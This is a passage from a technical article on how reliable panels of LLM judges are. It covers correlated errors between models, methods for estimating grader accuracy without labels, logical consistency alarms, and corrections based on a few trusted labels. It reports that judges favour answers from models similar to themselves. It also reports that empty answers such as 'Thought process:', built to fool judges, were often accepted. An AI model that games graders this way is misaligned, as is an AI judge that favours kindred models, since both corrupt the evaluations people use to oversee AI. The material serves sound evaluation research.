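On MNLI, there were 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, but unanimous independent judges would have been right on nearly all. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the other items.

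Some items are harder than others, which makes errors coincide even if the judges have no other connection. Kohli allowed for this by estimating error rates separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, but this adjustment explained only 6.8% of the gap. Human disagreement may be a poor measure of difficulty for models, so some of the remaining gap could come from items that mislead models but not people.

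The number of independent votes also depends on how much people agree about the target labels. Kohli deliberately included many contested items, and on 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, no label had the support of half the annotators. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, so contested items don't fully explain the low number. Ten randomly drawn human labels per item, scored in the same way on all the MNLI items, were worth 5.8.

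Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the sampling temperature made almost no difference to the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

More complex ways of combining the votes gained little. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, reached 70.7% accuracy on MNLI, slightly less than a plain majority vote. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items reached 72.2%. Across all four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

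### How many people is a panel worth?

Li and colleagues collected verdicts from 32 newer models on the same three parts of ChaosNLI. They found that the number of randomly chosen people equivalent to the panel depends on what they compared.

One way to count a panel's independent votes is to find how many people's labels, averaged together, would predict the distribution of human labels equally well. In the wet-coat example, one random person's label has an average squared distance of 0.54 from the distribution. For the average of m people's labels, this error is 0.54/m, so a panel with an error of 0.18 would be equivalent to three people. On MNLI, one person's label has an average error of 0.454 and the panel's error was 0.197, so the panel was equivalent to 2.3 people.

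Another option is to compare the diversity of errors. Li and colleagues subtract the human distribution from each verdict to get a list of errors for each judge. They rescale the lists to the same overall size and calculate the similarity of each pair, from −1 to 1. If q is the average squared similarity, a panel of k judges has a diversity of k/(1 + (k − 1)q). The panel's size in people is the number of random human labels per item that would be equally diverse.

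The last row of the table ignores the human distribution and counts only right and wrong verdicts, using the same formula as Kohli.

| What is matched | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution error | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Diversity of errors | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |
| Right-or-wrong mistakes | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |

By the first measure, a panel of 32 judges had 94–96% of the effective size that Li and colleagues project for an unlimited panel of similar models.

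Greater diversity doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Li and colleagues show this by comparing two panels of four judges on items on which people split 50–50. In one panel, judges 1 and 2 always agree, judges 3 and 4 always agree, and the two pairs are unrelated. In the other, any two judges have a similarity of 0.5.

| | Average similarity | Average squared similarity | Diversity | Distribution error |
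|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| All moderately similar | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2.29 | 0.31 |

The second panel is more diverse but has a larger error. The error depends on the average similarity, while diversity depends on the average squared similarity. Squaring turns a similarity of 0.5 into 0.25 but leaves a similarity of 1 unchanged, so the diversity measure understates the harm from many moderate similarities. It also scores opposite errors the same as identical ones, even though opposite errors cancel.

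The rescaling causes another difference because it removes the size of each judge's errors. A panel can be diverse because its members are badly wrong in different ways. On MNLI, ranking panels of equal size by diversity gave nearly the same order as ranking them by distribution error, with correlations of at least 0.96. On AlphaNLI the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.42, but they rose above 0.93 when Li and colleagues divided each panel's error by its members' average error.

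### Replacing members instead of adding them

Li and colleagues also started from the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them on the three ChaosNLI tasks and a set of comments rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, they found a swap that increased diversity by 25–56%, raised majority-vote accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points and reduced the distribution error by 10–25%.

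The new members were often poor judges. On SNLI, the best swap for diversity in the panel of seven replaced the judges ranked 1st and 4th in accuracy with those ranked 30th and 32nd. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%. Most of the removed judges' mistakes were ones that other members also made.

Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same 1,000 items, and an accuracy gain of 0.1 percentage points is a single item, so the smallest improvements could easily disappear on new data. Finding the swaps also required human labels.

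### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Across 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

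When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

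Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

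This similarity also affects verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found that the judges still favoured models similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the mistake as correct.

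The advantage of mixing model families varies between studies. The table gives average correlations between judges' errors.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models on RewardBench | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product descriptions | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The last row comes from *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), where judges in the same family were one model given three different prompts. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

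The most accurate judges can also have the most correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

Why this happens is unclear. Similar training data is a plausible cause, but none of these studies isolates its effect. To test whether preference training was the cause, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* fine-tuned three small models on preferences, and their errors became slightly less correlated.

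Wrong labels could also contribute to the correlation between judges' measured errors. Suppose two judges err independently on 5% of pairs, but 3% of the pairs are mislabelled. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, which alone produces a correlation of 0.33. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, randomly flipping up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation for the ten open-weight judges. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation less than that of judges that are rarely wrong.

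### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) made an influential case for panels. Kohli reports that, in its results, panels of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge across six datasets. Kohli argues that this is compatible with the weak results for the nine-judge panel, because Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average individual judge, not the best one.

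The newer results fit this explanation. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, while the panel scored 72.0%. Li and colleagues' 32-judge panel also beat its average member on all three tasks, by 2 to 5 points, but it beat its best member only on SNLI. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may therefore do better with a panel than with one judge picked at random.

Panels sometimes beat their best member by a few percentage points. Scarinci and colleagues used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims. The 21 judges were worth only 2.6 independent votes, but their majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. With three judges, accuracy was 91.8% for three different models and 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

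However, this comparison favours the panel. For 89% of the items, a generating program assigned the reference label and the panel's majority confirmed it, so the majority was correct by definition. An expert who checked 400 of these items disagreed with the label on 3% of them.

Adding weaker judges can raise the effective number of votes without improving the verdicts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models and five small open-weight ones were together worth 3.8 votes on RewardBench, but their majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a safety dataset where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%.

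Part of the higher count comes from the judges' unequal error rates. If one judge is wrong on 11% of items and another on 34%, their error correlation cannot exceed about 0.49, even if the weaker judge repeats every mistake of the stronger one. The average correlation between the two groups was only 0.07, so they also made largely different mistakes.

### Why counting votes requires labels

Every figure for effective votes in these studies depends on an answer key, because φ is a correlation between mistakes, and votes alone don't show which verdicts are mistakes. In the earlier example, three graders split 2–1 on six of ten responses. If the majority was right on every split, no two graders were wrong together, so φ is −0.25 and the panel has six effective votes. If the majority was wrong on every split, each pair of graders was wrong together twice, so φ is 0.17 and the panel has 2.25 effective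 votes.

The measures based on human distributions need even more labels, because they require several for each item. Li and colleagues' estimate of the panel's diversity on MNLI fell from 4.24 people to 3.35 with five human labels per item instead of 100, although the judges' verdicts had not changed. Kohli's count needs only one correct verdict per item, and it stabilised after about 200 to 300 items.

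## Can graders' accuracy be estimated without an answer key?

A developer can estimate each grader's accuracy from the votes alone by making an assumption about how the graders' mistakes are related. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that graders' mistakes are statistically independent given the correct verdict. Measured correlations in panels of LLM judges contradict this assumption, so it matters how inaccurate the estimates become when it fails.

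### Three graders and their agreement rates

Suppose graders return pass or fail, and grader i is right with probability pᵢ whichever verdict is correct. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 turns it into a product:

c₁₂ = 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

A third grader adds c₁₃ and c₂₃. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the accuracies of graders 2 and 3:

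(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

This method is the analogue of the three-cornered hat for verdicts. For example, if three graders have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their pairwise agreement rates are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, and the three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. The square root, 0.8, equals 2p₁ − 1, so p₁ is 0.9.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make p₁ equal to 0.1. Graders with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 agree exactly as often as these three, and reversing every verdict in the answer key turns one case into the other. To tell the two cases apart, the developer has to know that at least one grader is better than chance.

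If all three graders are wrong on the same random 20% of items and behave as before on the rest, each grader's accuracy falls by a fifth, but the agreement rates rise to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the shared error | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy with the shared error | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Estimate with the shared error | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

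The estimates go up as the graders get worse, because the formula treats all extra agreement as a sign of accuracy.

As with the three-cornered hat, an error that only some graders share can reverse the ranking. Suppose graders 1 and 2 always return the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while grader 3 errs independently and is right 90% of the time. Graders 1 and 2 agree with each other on every item, and each agrees with grader 3 on 66% of items. The formula then gives graders 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and grader 3 an accuracy of 66%.

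### Dawid and Skene's method

Few graders are equally accurate on good and bad responses. A lenient judge, for instance, passes nearly all the good ones and many of the bad ones. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that lets a grader's accuracy differ between categories and works with any number of categories. Their graders were doctors who had assessed the same patients and did not always agree.

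The method gives every grader a table of error rates, with the probability of each verdict for each correct verdict. It fills in the tables and the answer key together:

1. Start with a guess at the correct verdicts, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as an answer key, and calculate how common each correct verdict is and how often each grader makes each mistake.
3. Use these rates to calculate, for each item, the probability of each possible correct verdict.
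4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guess, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses the independence assumption to multiply the judges' probabilities. Suppose half of all responses are good. Judge 1 passes 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, judge 2 passes 80% and 30%, and judge 3 passes 60% and 10%. On one response, judges 1 and 2 vote pass and judge 3 votes fail. A good response would get these votes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288, and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054. The probability that the response is good is 0.288/(0.288 + 0.054), or 84%.

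Multiplying the probabilities treats each vote as independent evidence. If judge 2 were a copy of judge 1, the calculation would give 90%. The correct answer would be 67%, using judges 1 and 3 alone, because the copy's vote adds no information.

The method has the same flipping problem as the three-grader formula. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to LLM judges, picks the version that agrees better with the majority vote. It then uses the spread of the final probabilities to measure doubt about each item. Two items with the same 2–1 split can get different values, depending on which judge dissented.

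### Diagnostic tests without a gold standard

Medical statisticians have the same problem when no test shows for certain who is ill. Whether they can estimate error rates depends partly on whether they observe at least as many numbers as there are unknowns. If graders judge each response good or bad, each grader has two error rates, and the share of good responses is also unknown, so three graders give seven unknowns. Their votes can form eight patterns, but the frequencies add up to one, so any seven determine the eighth. Seven frequencies are just enough to solve for the unknowns if the graders' errors are independent, but they leave no extra data to test that assumption.

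With two graders, there are five unknowns and only three independent frequencies. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if they are used on two populations with different rates of the disease. The second population adds one unknown and three frequencies, so there are six of each. A developer could do the same with responses from a strong and a weak language model. But the method requires the graders' error rates to be the same for both models' responses, and a weak model's mistakes may well be easier to spot.

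Adding tests makes it possible to check for dependence, though the check can be weak. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models for Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found that in models that allow dependence between tests, choosing the wrong form of dependence biases the estimated error rates. With only a few tests, the data often cannot show which form is right, because models that give quite different error rates fit about equally well.

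The three graders with a shared error are an extreme case. If half the responses are good, three independent graders with accuracies of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.78 would produce every pattern of votes exactly as often as the graders with the shared error do, so more items would not help distinguish the two cases.

### When errors may be dependent

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from an equation that holds for any two graders with two possible verdicts. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the share of items on which both are wrong, then

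a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

If the errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁e₂, and three graders are enough to solve the equations. Otherwise there are more unknowns than equations, so Platanios and colleagues look for the solution closest to independence in which the graders are better than chance. On two real datasets, their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies.

This approach works when the true dependence is weak. It would fail in the example with a shared error, where graders 1 and 2 are both wrong on 21.6% of items, compared with 10.1% if their errors were independent. The equations also have a solution with no dependence, and the method would select it even though it is wrong.

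*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) calls even the solution for independent errors incorrect. One difficulty is that graders can err independently within each class but not across all items. Suppose two graders err independently within each class, each is right on 90% of good responses and 60% of bad ones, and the two classes are the same size. They are both wrong on 8.5% of all items, although multiplying their overall error rates of 25% gives 6.25%. Bad responses have the same effect here as the misleading items in the discussion of Condorcet's theorem.

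With no assumption about dependence among graders, their votes provide no information about quality. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove this for the share of good responses in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. If each pattern of votes were as common among good responses as among bad ones, the observed votes would be the same whether 1% or 99% of the responses were good. Assuming that good responses get at least as many passes as bad ones doesn't rule this out, because both could get the same number.

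A confidence interval cannot solve the problem. Chen and colleagues show that if a method always returns an interval, and that interval contains the true share 95% of the time whatever the dependence among the judges, then the interval must run from 0 to 100% in at least 90% of cases. They get narrower bounds by using outside evidence about the judges' accuracy.

Dependence between judges' votes can also be informative if its form is known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a case where every judge passes half the responses in each of two classes. In one class the votes are only weakly related, so a large panel splits about evenly. In the other, most judges vote the same way, whether pass or fail. A method that assumes independence does no better than always guessing the more common class,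 but with enough judges, the size of the majority identifies the class almost perfectly.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a similar result for judges who are individually better than chance. They report that modelling the dependence improved on the classical methods in tests of relevance, toxicity and summary quality with six LLM judges. In the case with evenly split passes, though, one could not tell from the votes alone which pattern belongs to the good responses and would need other information.

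### Learning which judges to trust

Several methods from 2026 estimate the reliability of LLM judges from their comparisons. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley-Terry model for this purpose. If language models i and j have qualities sᵢ and sⱼ, the probability that judge k prefers a response from model i is

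sigmoid(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where γₖ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes good models from bad ones. In one panel of eight judges, the estimates ranged from 3.51 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo to 0.05 for a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained. When two models' qualities differ by 1, the top judge would prefer the better model 97% of the time and the bottom one 51% of the time. The method estimates the qualities and the values of γ together, so judges who choose almost at random have little influence on the ranking.

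Changing the sign of every quality and every γ leaves all the probabilities the same, which is the flipping problem again. Xu, Tan and colleagues solve it by requiring every γ to be positive, which rules out judges that systematically prefer worse models.

They tested the method on 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, using ten LLM judges. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 when all judges had equal weight. In simulations, equal weighting also gave confidence intervals that became less reliable with more data, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting the judges raised the ranking's correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. However, the reference was the method's own ranking from the full data, which favours the weighted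 version.

The method assumes that the judges err independently, given the models' qualities and the judges' γ values. If every judge gives the same bonus to models that write long answers, the bonus becomes part of the estimated quality, and a judge whose judgments closely track answer length can get a high γ. Xu, Tan and colleagues caution that γ measures how sharply a judge separates models along the learned ranking, not how objectively correct its judgments are.

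*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, but divides by σₖ instead of multiplying by γₖ, and fits it to the probabilities that judges assign to each preference. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores, the rank correlation between eight judges' combined ranking and the human scores was 0.451 with simple averaging, 0.494 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.505 with the new method. The best single judge reached 0.504 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so the panel gained almost nothing over it. A developer without labels would not have known which judge was best, but the weights would have given a useful hint.

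A judge's weight, 1/σₖ, correlates more strongly with its consistency than with its agreement with human scores. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On SummEval, the weight's correlation was 0.90 with freedom from such cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human scores. On a set of chatbot dialogues, the figures were 0.93 and 0.67. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, so it would look highly reliable. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method without labels can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

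The discrete version of CARE, by Zhao and colleagues, sorts the judges into three groups. It assumes that the groups' judgments are independent given a response's quality and a hidden confounder, such as its length. It then uses how all three groups' judgments vary together to estimate how quality and the confounder affect each judge. The next table gives its accuracy on six datasets with categorical or preference labels.

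| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE, discrete version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.1% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote on three datasets but fell 15 points behind on both PKU tasks. It cannot represent a confounder shared by the graders, so it may have counted agreement caused by a confounder as evidence of accuracy. CARE beat both methods on every dataset, so allowing for a confounder seems to help in practice.

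The size of CARE's improvement depends on the method it is compared with. The largest reduction in error that Zhao and colleagues report, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote on a dataset of numerical ratings. Plain averaging beat the majority vote on that dataset, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than that of averaging.

CARE was also tested on empty answers designed to fool judges. When an answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", the majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE never did. For "Step by step", CARE reduced the rate only from 57% to 39%.

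### Disagreement between two training runs

For neural networks trained from scratch, a simpler estimate of the error rate is how often two of them disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of test images could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. In practice, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. This held even for networks that were wrong on more than half the images.

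Let q be the share of possible training runs that would vote pass on an item. Two random runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A random run is wrong with probability 1 − q if the item should pass and q if it should fail. Jiang and colleagues prove that the average error equals the average disagreement if the ensemble is calibrated, meaning that among items with a given q, a fraction q should pass. The table shows this for 100 items on which 80% of runs vote pass.

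| Items that should pass | Average error of a run | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 32% |
| 80 | 32% | 32% |
| 60 | 44% | 32% |

Only the middle row is calibrated. The disagreement is the same in every row because it depends only on the votes.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the estimate's accuracy depends entirely on calibration. They show that the disagreement rate is the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities predict, so it is right when those probabilities are right on average. The same result holds for a single network that outputs probabilities. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which makes the method circular, and Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also found that ensembles are less well calibrated where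 their members disagree more, even on familiar data, so the estimate is least reliable in the cases where developers most need it.

The bias-variance decomposition leads to the same conclusion. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) shows that, when each category is coded as a separate 0/1 variable, the disagreement rate equals the variance of the verdicts and the error rate equals half their expected squared error. Ignoring label noise, the expected squared error is squared bias plus variance, so the error rate equals the disagreement rate only if the squared bias equals the variance. Calibration ensures this equality on average, but calibration cannot be confirmed from the votes.

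Later work has found uses for disagreement that do not need exact calibration. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ways of predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data. On two image datasets where calibration failed, ranking models by agreement between networks still closely matched ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.93 and, on the dataset with the worse calibration, 0.98.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses labels from familiar data to predict accuracy on new data. For many neural networks, accuracy on new data is a linear function of accuracy on familiar data, and agreement between pairs of networks follows almost the same line. Suppose pairs that agree on 80% and 90% of familiar items agree on 60% and 75% of new ones. On the line through these values, the rate on new data is 1.5 times the rate on familiar data, minus 60 percentage points. A network that is right on 86% of familiar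 items should be right on about 69% of new ones. A developer can check without labels whether the agreement rates lie on a line, but the paper does not claim that the accuracies always follow it.

Disagreement can also help find individual mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) run a second language model on the first model's answer and measure how unlikely the words are according to the second model. On general knowledge and mathematics questions, this measure indicated wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. It should work less well for mistakes that both models would make.

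A panel of LLM judges differs from repeated runs of one training procedure, and its votes may be poorly calibrated. Unanimous verdicts from a calibrated panel are always right, but Kohli's nine judges were wrong 9% of the time when they were unanimous.

### What follows from logic alone

Some conclusions about accuracy need no assumption about how graders' errors are related. Suppose two graders disagree on 6 of 10 responses. They may both be right on the 4 where they agree, but at most one of them is right on each of the other 6. Together they give at most 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 correct verdicts, so their accuracies add up to at most 1.4. If one is right on 9 of the 10 responses, the other is right on at most 5. In general, two graders' accuracies add up to at most 1 plus their agreement rate.

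Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues use such limits to build an alarm. The developer sets a requirement, such as at least 75% accuracy for every grader, and the alarm goes off when the graders' disagreements prove that at least one falls short. For example, two graders who differ on 6 of 10 responses cannot both meet the 75% requirement, because their accuracies would have to add up to at least 1.5 and their disagreement limits the sum to 1.4.

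Accuracy requirements can also apply to good and bad responses separately. Suppose one grader passes 90 of 100 responses and another passes 10, and each must be right on more than half of the good responses and more than half of the bad ones. The lenient grader fails only 10 responses, so it can meet the requirement only if fewer than 20 are bad. The strict grader passes only 10, so it can meet the requirement only if fewer than 20 are good. Both conditions cannot hold for 100 responses, so at least one grader does not meet the requirement.

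The alarm has to check every possible number of good responses. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues give an example in which one grader passes 60 of 100 responses and another passes 20. If 60 responses are good, the second grader can be right on at most 20 of them, too few to meet the requirement. But if 30 are good, both graders could meet it, so the alarm should not go off.

A computer can do the same check with more graders and categories. The unknowns are the numbers of items with each combination of votes and correct verdict. These numbers cannot be negative, and for each combination of votes they must add up to the observed count. Requiring a minimum accuracy is also a linear condition once the number of items in each class is fixed. If no answer key satisfies all the conditions, the alarm goes off.

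A single grader's totals rule out many possibilities. For ten responses, there are 286 possible combinations of how many are good, how many good ones the grader passes, and how many bad ones it fails. If the grader passed four responses and failed six, only 35 of these combinations remain. Counting how often two graders give each pair of answers can rule out more. For example, two graders might each choose A for ten items and a tie for the other ten, but never agree on an item. Their separate totals are compatible with both being perfect, but at most one of them can be right on each item, so their accuracies add up to at most 1.

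Agreement never sets off the alarm, because graders who agree on everything could all be right or could all share the same mistake. The alarm also cannot identify which grader is at fault, and it may go off because some items have no single correct verdict. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) suggests applying the same logic to the people who write answer keys. Human experts agreed on about 80% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses used to test judges. Two experts who agree at that rate cannot both have accuracy above 90%.

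### A false alarm in the published example

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates the alarm with 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, using GPT-4 as one grader and the majority judgment of the benchmark's authors as the other. Each verdict is A, B or tie. The paper concludes from the verdicts alone that the two graders cannot both be right at least half the time on every label. The answer key in the next table, which uses the paper's own counts, shows that this conclusion is wrong. The table's last two columns give the number of correct verdicts.

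| GPT-4's verdict | Authors' verdict | Comparisons | Possible correct verdict | GPT-4 right | Authors right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A | 3 | 3 |
| A | B | 2 | A | 2 | 0 |
| Tie | A | 1 | A | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 10 | B | 10 | 10 |
| Tie | B | 5 | B | 0 | 5 |
| Tie | B | 1 | Tie | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie | 3 | 3 |

With this key, GPT-4 is right on 5 of the 6 comparisons where A is correct, 10 of the 15 where B is correct, and all 4 ties. The authors are right on 4 of the 6 A comparisons, all 15 B comparisons, and 3 of the 4 ties. Both graders are right at least two thirds of the time on every label, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off.

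*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts*, which followed a month later, uses only each grader's totals and states that any threshold above 46% would trigger the alarm. It also swaps the graders' totals, which doesn't affect the result. The key in the table fits these totals too, so 46% is also too low.

The two graders cannot both be right more than two thirds of the time on every label. One grader chose A only 4 times, one chose B only 10 times, and one chose a tie only 3 times. If both were above two thirds on every label, A could be correct on at most 5 comparisons, B on at most 14 and a tie on at most 4, which accounts for only 23 of the 25 comparisons.

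Judged against human experts' verdicts, each grader was right less than half the time on one label. One was right on 1 of the 4 comparisons where the experts preferred A, and the other on 1 of 7 ties. Finding this out requires an answer key. The error in the example does not affect the alarm's logic, but it makes the alarm look more sensitive than it is. These two graders disagreed on 9 of 25 comparisons, and the alarm still could not rule out that both were right two thirds of the time on every label.

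### Testing one grader against a rubric

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a test that needs neither labels nor a second grader. It relies on a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine the correct verdict. For each item, the grader must produce a similar item and a verdict. A program then picks one of two checks at random. One compares the overall results on the criteria, and the other checks that parts of the new item meet the same criteria as parts of the original.

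According to de Wynter's proof, a grader that cannot determine the item's label passes a round with probability at most 1/4, and therefore passes three rounds with probability at most 1/64, or about 1.6%. The program must be able to apply the criteria correctly itself, which is easier for de Wynter's artificial strings of zeros and ones than for open-ended writing.

The proof also assumes that the rubric fully determines the correct verdict. De Wynter notes that if a developer writes the rubric, the guarantee applies to that rubric and not to an unknown truth. For example, if a rubric for factual answers requires only that each claim have a citation, a judge could pass every challenge and still accept an answer with invented citations.

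## How far does a small set of trusted labels help?

An anchor, such as a batch of human labels or an exact checker, lets a developer check the graders against a source outside the panel. In an earlier example, three graders gave a short reply an average of 5 and a long reply an average of 8, but their scores alone could not show whether they all favoured length. If a trusted rater gives the short reply 8 and the long one 5, the comparison shows that the graders underrated the first by 3 points and overrated the second by 3. Trusted labels cost far more than machine grades, so it matters how much a few hundred of them can achieve.

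### Correcting a pass rate

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it fails. If θ is the true share of correct responses, the judge's pass rate is

reported rate = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

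true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6 passes 70% of a model's responses. The true share of correct responses is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3/0.55, or about 54.5%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 545 are correct, and the judge passes about 518 of them, along with about 182 of the 455 incorrect ones.

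Uncorrected pass rates also make models look more alike than they are. With this judge, two models with true rates of 50% and 60% would score 67.5% and 73%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. This judge overrates models with true rates below 89% and underrates those above it.

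The formula also works for a panel, with the majority verdict in place of the single judge's. The panel's sensitivity and specificity already include the effect of any errors its members share, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the members err independently.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the correction to a pass mark instead of a result, adjusting the safety limit on a model's failure rate. If a judge flags 90% of failures and 20% of acceptable responses, a 10% limit on failures becomes a 27% limit on flagged responses (0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1).

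### When the error rates are estimates

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled responses, and dividing by a number like 0.55 magnifies any mistake. Write q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, and suppose people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect responses. If the judge has graded a very large number of other responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

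[(1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

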